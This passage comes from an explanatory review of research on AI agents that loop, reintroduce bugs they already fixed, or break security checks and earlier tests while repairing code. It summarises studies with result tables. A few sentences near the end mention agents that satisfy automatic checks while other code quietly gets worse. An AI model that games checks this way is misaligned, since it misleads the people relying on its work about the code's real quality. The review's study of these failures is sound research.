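loss = −log σ(0.05 × (log r₁ − log r₂))

where r₁ is the better action's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, r₂ is the same ratio for the repeated action, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of marking the server and cuts that of the repeated search to a tenth, the loss falls to 0.62.

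For Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues used 8,000 pairs, 83% of them from attempts that failed the task. They trained the other models on pairs from those models' own attempts. These are the results on new CodeGym tasks:

| Model | Tasks with a loop | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
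| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model almost stopped looping but solved barely more tasks, partly because it often ended the task instead. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, and took the action that had ended the loop about as often as before. With a higher learning rate, loops nearly disappeared (0.7%), but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

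An agent can also succeed more often without looping less. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, its CodeGym success rate rose to 31.3%, but it still looped in 55.3% of tasks. When they trained it on CodeGym pairs as well, it succeeded in 30.3% of tasks and looped in 10.1%.

The reduction in looping transferred fairly well to other tasks. After training only on CodeGym pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate on a web research test fell from 22.4% to 6.4%. Qwen3-32B's loop rate on household tasks in ALFWorld fell from 64.9% to 54.5%, and its success rate there rose from 33.6% to 42.5%. But less looping didn't always raise the success rate. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, training on the mixed pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

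### Calling a stronger model when an agent loops

Yu and colleagues use loops as a signal to get help, without any training. Jev normally chooses every action, but if it proposes one it has already taken twice in the same observed state, the software blocks that action and lets a stronger language model choose up to two actions. Jev then resumes, and another loop can bring the stronger model back.

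In one ALFWorld task, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. After Jev tried to examine the microwave a third time, the stronger model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34, whereas without help it reached the 100-step limit.

The table shows success rates, with averages over seven stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in the last three columns:

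| Tasks | Jev alone | Jev with repeats blocked | Jev with help | Stronger model alone | Cost saved by using Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 71% |
| Map reading | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 31% |
| Cooking | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% | 46% |

The timing of the help seems to matter. In map reading, the success rate was 99% when GLM-5.3 took over after loops and 74% when it took over at random moments for about the same total number of actions. But each random takeover lasted only one action, so the advantage of taking over after loops may come partly from getting two actions in a row.

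Working alone, GPT-6 Astra solved every task in all three environments, so loops in worlds this simple are now mainly a problem for cheaper models. When it helped Jev in the cooking game, however, it solved only 83 of the 100 tasks. In each of the 17 failures, Jev had done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient. Waiting for a loop before helping can't prevent such a mistake, because it can ruin a task without being repeated.

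## Bug fixes that undo one another

A programming agent can return to an earlier bug even when every step looks like progress. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in AIDE, an agent that builds machine-learning models by writing and running code. One program contained bug A. The next version fixed A but introduced bug B, and in trying to fix B, the agent brought back A.

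This is the pattern in Sutskever's anecdote, and here the cause is fairly clear. When AIDE debugs a program, its prompt includes only the previous version, so by the third version the model had no record that A had been a problem. In another run, the agent found that a library wasn't installed and replaced it, then tried to import the missing library again several steps later. Wang and colleagues came across the cycle while inspecting runs and don't report how common such cycles were. A missing record can't easily explain Sutskever's own example, because the model presumably still had the conversation in its context.

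### Repeated fixing without a memory

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, deliberately created this kind of memory loss. They gave a model a short program, told it that the program might or might not contain bugs, and asked for a correction. The model then repeatedly received its own latest version with the same request, but no earlier versions or test results. Something similar can happen when a user approves changes without reading them, or when one agent passes code to another.

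If the model always writes its most likely output, each program has exactly one successor. Repeated fixing is then a map from programs to programs:

next version = f(current version)

A program is a fixed point if f returns it unchanged, for instance because the model reports no bugs. In a cycle, the model goes through two or more versions and returns to the first. Because it sees only the current version, it then repeats the same changes forever.

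In one such cycle, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was correcting a program that calculates the length of a text. It changed "l - k + 1" to "l - k", then reversed the change in the next round. Each time, it criticized a formula in its explanation and then inserted that same formula.

The experiments covered 20 competitive programming problems with 40 human submissions each, and most submissions were a few dozen lines long. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests. The second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model worked in two ways, rewriting the whole file or making one edit per round to fix the most important bug.

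Wang-Lin and colleagues measured two rates. The repair rate, a, is the chance that a round turns an incorrect program into a correct one. The damage rate, b, is the chance that it turns a correct program into an incorrect one. These are the rates in percent for runs that started from correct programs, with and without randomness in the model's output. Such runs have a repair rate because the model sometimes repaired what it had damaged:

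| Model and type of edit | Repair, no randomness | Damage, no randomness | Repair, with randomness | Damage, with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | 6.2 | 29.3 | 2.0 | 21.6 |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0 | 16.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, single edits | 4.1 | 42.4 | 0.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in all eight comparisons. In runs that started from incorrect programs, it was higher in seven of eight. The exception was Gemini rewriting whole files without randomness, which had a repair rate of 10.1% and a damage rate of 7.3%.

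### A model with two states

A simple calculation shows where such rates lead. Suppose every program is either correct or incorrect, and the two rates never change. Then:

share correct after a round = (1 − b) × share correct before + a × share incorrect before

Whatever the starting share of correct programs, it eventually settles at a ÷ (a + b), where repairs and damage balance. For Gemini with single edits and randomness, starting from correct programs, the repair rate a is 0.020 and the damage rate b is 0.216. At those rates, of 100 correct programs, about 78 would be correct after one round, 62 after two, 32 after five, 15 after ten and 8 in the long run.

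By the same formula, another blind round at these rates helps only if the chance that the program is already correct is below about 8%. If that chance is 50%, one more round lowers it to about 40%.

This is an illustration because it assumes constant rates, and the measurements suggest that they vary. When Gemini started from incorrect programs with the same settings, a was 0.007 and b was 0.187, which gives a long-run share of about 4%. If the rates were constant, the starting point wouldn't matter. The model probably leaves some programs alone and keeps damaging others.

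Run length also affects the averages. Runs with randomness could last 100 rounds, so a program the model left unchanged could count as undamaged many times. Runs without randomness ended as soon as an earlier version of the program reappeared. This may be why Gemini's damage rate for whole-file rewrites was 1.5% with randomness and 16.5% without it. If so, losses in the first few rounds could be larger than the calculation suggests.

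### Why single edits go in circles

Single edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep a program's logic consistent when it rewrites everything at once. A single edit may leave two parts of the program mismatched, and a later edit has to compensate.

They also suggest that a model can often write a given program correctly in only one way. When it rewrites the file, it produces that version and accepts it. When it makes single edits, it has to work with someone else's solution and may treat a correct but unfamiliar approach as a bug. They didn't test this second explanation.

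Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final program was correct depended on the round in which the process stopped. A run can also reach a fixed point because an edit failed. The model has to quote the lines that each edit replaces. If the quotation doesn't match the file, the software leaves the program unchanged and the run ends, even though the model had just proposed a fix.

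To find out what triggers needless fixes, Wang-Lin and colleagues asked the Qwen model whether each program contained a bug and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute. They took the average activations for programs it confidently called buggy and subtracted the average for those it confidently called correct. The difference is a direction that they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model was fixing code.

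Subtracting the direction stopped all edits, so the model left every correct program intact but repaired none of the incorrect ones. Adding it made the model report more problems. In one example, the model described a program that only prints "Hello, World!" as both correct and buggy in the same sentence.

Wang-Lin and colleagues describe this direction as an internal representation of "buggy code", but they built it from the model's own verdicts, so it seems to represent the model's suspicion more than the presence of real bugs. Changing it raises or lowers both rates together. In the two-state model, halving both rates would leave 57% of the programs correct after five rounds instead of 32%, but the long-run share of correct programs would still be 8%. To raise that share, the model has to get better at telling real bugs from imaginary ones, which probably requires more information, such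 as test results.

### Security checks that pass and then fail

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied models that do get such information. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote code in Terraform, a language for setting up cloud services such as storage and networks. One tool checked whether the code was valid, and another whether it followed security rules. The model then had up to five rounds to repair the errors. Running 458 scenarios in 15 configurations produced 5,968 timelines, each a sequence of versions of the same code.

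In this study, a regression is a security check that passes in one version and fails in the next. Because one check can apply to several parts of a system, regressions can be counted loosely or strictly. Suppose a system has two storage buckets, and both are encrypted before a repair but only one afterwards. The loose count includes this case because the check now fails for one bucket, while the strict count leaves it out because the check still passes for the other. Regressions occurred in 13.8% of timelines by the loose count and 3.3% by the strict count.

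Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure and consider most of the other regressions measurement artifacts. Some of them must be, because if one bucket is encrypted and the other isn't, both before and after a repair, the loose count includes a regression although nothing has changed. But a bucket that loses its encryption is a real security problem, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

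Both figures also include many timelines in which the study couldn't have detected a regression. Only 4,440 repair steps had security results both before and after the repair, so at least a quarter of the timelines had no such step. Of these 4,440 steps, 24.8% had a regression by the loose count and 5.2% by the strict one.

Under the loose count, 36.6% of regressions disappeared later in the timeline, usually in the next round. Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of timelines had a check that went from passing to failing and back, or the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with the 13.8%, since both patterns include a pass followed by a failure. They may have counted switches across versions that the security tool couldn't read.

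Earlier studies of this kind of repair missed regressions because they reported only the best score so far, which can never fall. If one version passes 82% of the checks and the next passes 78%, the reported score stays at 82%. In these timelines, the actual average fell from 83.4% in the fourth round to 82.6% in the fifth. Some of that small drop may come from a change in which timelines were left, because 1,393 had results in the fourth round and only 1,029 in the fifth. Reporting the best score is fair if a system saves every version and delivers the best one, but misleading if it delivers the last.

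Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. In 79% of the steps with a regression, the model had restructured the code, for instance by adding or removing whole resources. These results seem to contradict the finding that whole-file rewrites are safer than single edits. But Agyekum and Santos didn't set the size of the changes, and harder problems may both require bigger changes and cause more regressions. The two findings also involve different kinds of code. A model can easily rewrite a 40-line program consistently, while a long description of a cloud system has many settings that a rewrite can drop.

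### Repairs in several places

The models in these experiments were small or fairly old. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested coding agents that included stronger models on 404 bugs in Java and Python projects. Each bug required changes in at least two separate places, so an agent could easily fix one part and break another. The agents' instructions told them to run the tests and make sure that nothing else had broken:

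| Agent and model | Bugs fixed | Repairs that left more tests failing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 1.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 10.4% |

The agents that fixed the most bugs also did the least damage, so there was no sign of a trade-off. The last column is a minimum because it compares only the total number of failing tests, so a repair that fixes three tests and breaks two others counts as an improvement.

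A few very bad repairs can dominate the averages. Qwen Code's repairs left 1.5 more tests failing on average, but a single repair that added 543 failures accounts for about 90% of that increase.

### Fixing one bug after another

A repair can also pass its own tests but cause problems for the next repair. *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Most chains have three bugs, and the bugs in each chain involve overlapping parts of the code.

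Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted every bug under two main conditions. In the first, each bug started from a clean state, in which the project's own developers had fixed all the earlier bugs in the chain. In the second, the agent worked through the chain in order and had to build on its own earlier changes. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs from a clean state and 36.5% in sequence. A variant of the second condition also let the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next. These are the success rates in percent for the chains of three:

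| Model and condition | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, clean state | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5, in sequence | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5.5, in sequence with conversation | 61.9 | 44.7 | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, clean state | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in sequence | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in sequence with conversation | 60.5 | 39.0 | 25.0 |

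The first bug serves as a control because it starts from the same code in every condition, and the scores on it are nearly identical. The models did better on the later bugs when they started from a clean state, so those bugs aren't harder in themselves. But the clean state also included the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which may have helped.

The average share of chains in which a model fixed every bug fell only slightly, from 20.0% when starting from a clean state to 17.0% when working in sequence. If successful repairs often caused the next one to fail, this share should have fallen much more. Much of the drop in individual repairs therefore probably comes from chains in which the model had failed to fix an earlier bug and then had to build on unfinished work.

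The causes Jin and colleagues identified support this interpretation. They examined 318 later bugs that an agent had fixed when starting from a clean state but failed to fix in sequence. When they could trace a failure to an earlier repair, that repair had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In a chain from the medical imaging project MONAI, the developers' fix involved five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and its next repair failed even though it made the right change to the right file.

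The agent may not be at fault in all such cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the later tests sometimes depend on work not described in the earlier bug report, and a human programmer with the same report might also have left it out.

In 40% of the 318 failures, the agent broke something that had worked before. In the rest, it either left the bug in place without breaking anything else or produced no usable change. Jin and colleagues show that repairs interfere with one another, but they don't report how often an agent brought back a bug it had fixed earlier.

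### Adding features to the agent's own code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them several times. The 36 problems have 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code, then adds JavaScript and C++, and later adds searches based on the structure of the code. At every stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

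A stage counts as solved in isolation if the program passes all the new tests. It counts as strictly solved only if the program also passes every test from the earlier stages. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard for this benchmark, had these results in November 2026, converted here from percentages into numbers of stages:

| Model | New tests passed | All tests passed | New tests passed but an older one failed |
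|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 28 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 32 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 28 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 29 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54 | 26 | 28 |

In about half of the stages where the new features worked completely, something from an earlier stage failed. Not all of these failures are regressions, because if the agent overlooks an unusual case in the first stage and never notices, every later stage also fails the strict test. The last column is therefore an upper limit on how often an agent broke older features while adding working ones.

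Newer models have improved little on the strict measure. GPT-6 Astra strictly solved 32 stages and GPT-5.5 solved 29, a small gain compared with recent progress on other programming tasks.

Later stages may fail partly because the code gets steadily messier. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in functions that are already complicated, and found that this share increased in 77% of runs. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

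But messy code barely predicted failure. The correlation between this measure and success at the next stage was −0.02. When instructed to avoid bloated code, GPT-5.5 lowered its score on the measure from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it strictly solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing the model what it has already tried might help it avoid AIDE's cycle, but the evidence is mixed. A record of failed tool calls makes agents less likely to repeat them. With repairs, when Jin and colleagues let agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next, the average success rate rose only from 36.5% to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. The researchers point out that a longer conversation can't undo damage that is already in the code.

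The conversations in that experiment were about other bugs, though. A history of attempts at the same bug might help more, since it would show the model that it had just reversed its own change, but Wang-Lin and colleagues didn't test this. The form of the record may matter too. Working in sequence lowered success rates by 33% when agents kept their full record within each bug and by 40% when the software summarized it. This fits Patel's complaint that Claude Code reversed improvements after its summary had left out the reasons for them.

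A list of known bugs would be shorter than a full history. The engineers who worked with Wang and colleagues proposed adding one to AIDE's debugging prompt, but the paper only mentions a separate project to evaluate the idea. Such a list would probably stop an agent from importing a missing library twice. It might help less when fixing either of two bugs brings back the other, because the agent could know about both and still have no design that avoids them. Agyekum and Santos suggest warning the agent when a check that used to pass starts to fail, but they haven't tested this either.

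The argument for regression tests is stronger. If software rejects every edit that makes a passing test fail, the damage rate for the tested behaviour is zero by construction, and repairs can add up over many rounds even if the repair rate is low. The measured evidence is weaker than this argument. In the study by Nashid and colleagues, the best agents could run tests and rarely left more of them failing than before, but weaker agents with the same tests did so about five times as often. The study also did not include agents without tests for comparison.

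Automatically rejecting edits also has drawbacks. Some repairs have to break one part of a program before they can fix another, and a strict rule would block the first step. Agents may also satisfy the checks while other parts of the code get worse. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier study in which accepting only code that passed a security scan increased hidden deterioration from 12.5% to 20.8%.

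Agyekum and Santos give the most specific advice on when to stop, which is after the third round. The average share of passed checks was 81.7% after two rounds and 83.1% after three, and it never rose above 83.4%. But they drew this rule from the same timelines and didn't test it on new ones, and the mix of timelines changed from round to round. The right number of rounds probably also depends on the model and the kind of code.

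Letting the model decide when to stop is risky, because models in experiments by Wang-Lin and colleagues kept reporting bugs in correct programs. Software can detect an exact cycle by comparing each new version with the earlier ones, as the researchers did to end their runs. This avoids further rounds but doesn't show which version in the cycle is right. Tests can help choose, and a system that keeps every version can deliver the one that passes the most tests.

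### Whether reinforcement learning plays a part

None of these studies links alternating bugs to RL, because none compares the same model before and after RL on repeated repairs. A simpler explanation for the cycles in AIDE and in the blind experiments is that a model that can't see its earlier versions can reintroduce bugs it had already fixed, however its developers trained it.

RL could still contribute to the problem. Coding environments usually present a program with a real bug and end the attempt when the agent submits its fix. Training on such tasks might make a model treat every program as buggy, and it wouldn't reward the model for leaving code that is easy to repair later. But the graders in these environments often run tests that passed before the change, so RL should discourage regressions within a single task.

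The needless fixes in the blind experiments are consistent with the idea that models learn to expect bugs, but the prompt could also have caused them. It described the model as an expert debugger and included an instruction to look for bugs in every round.
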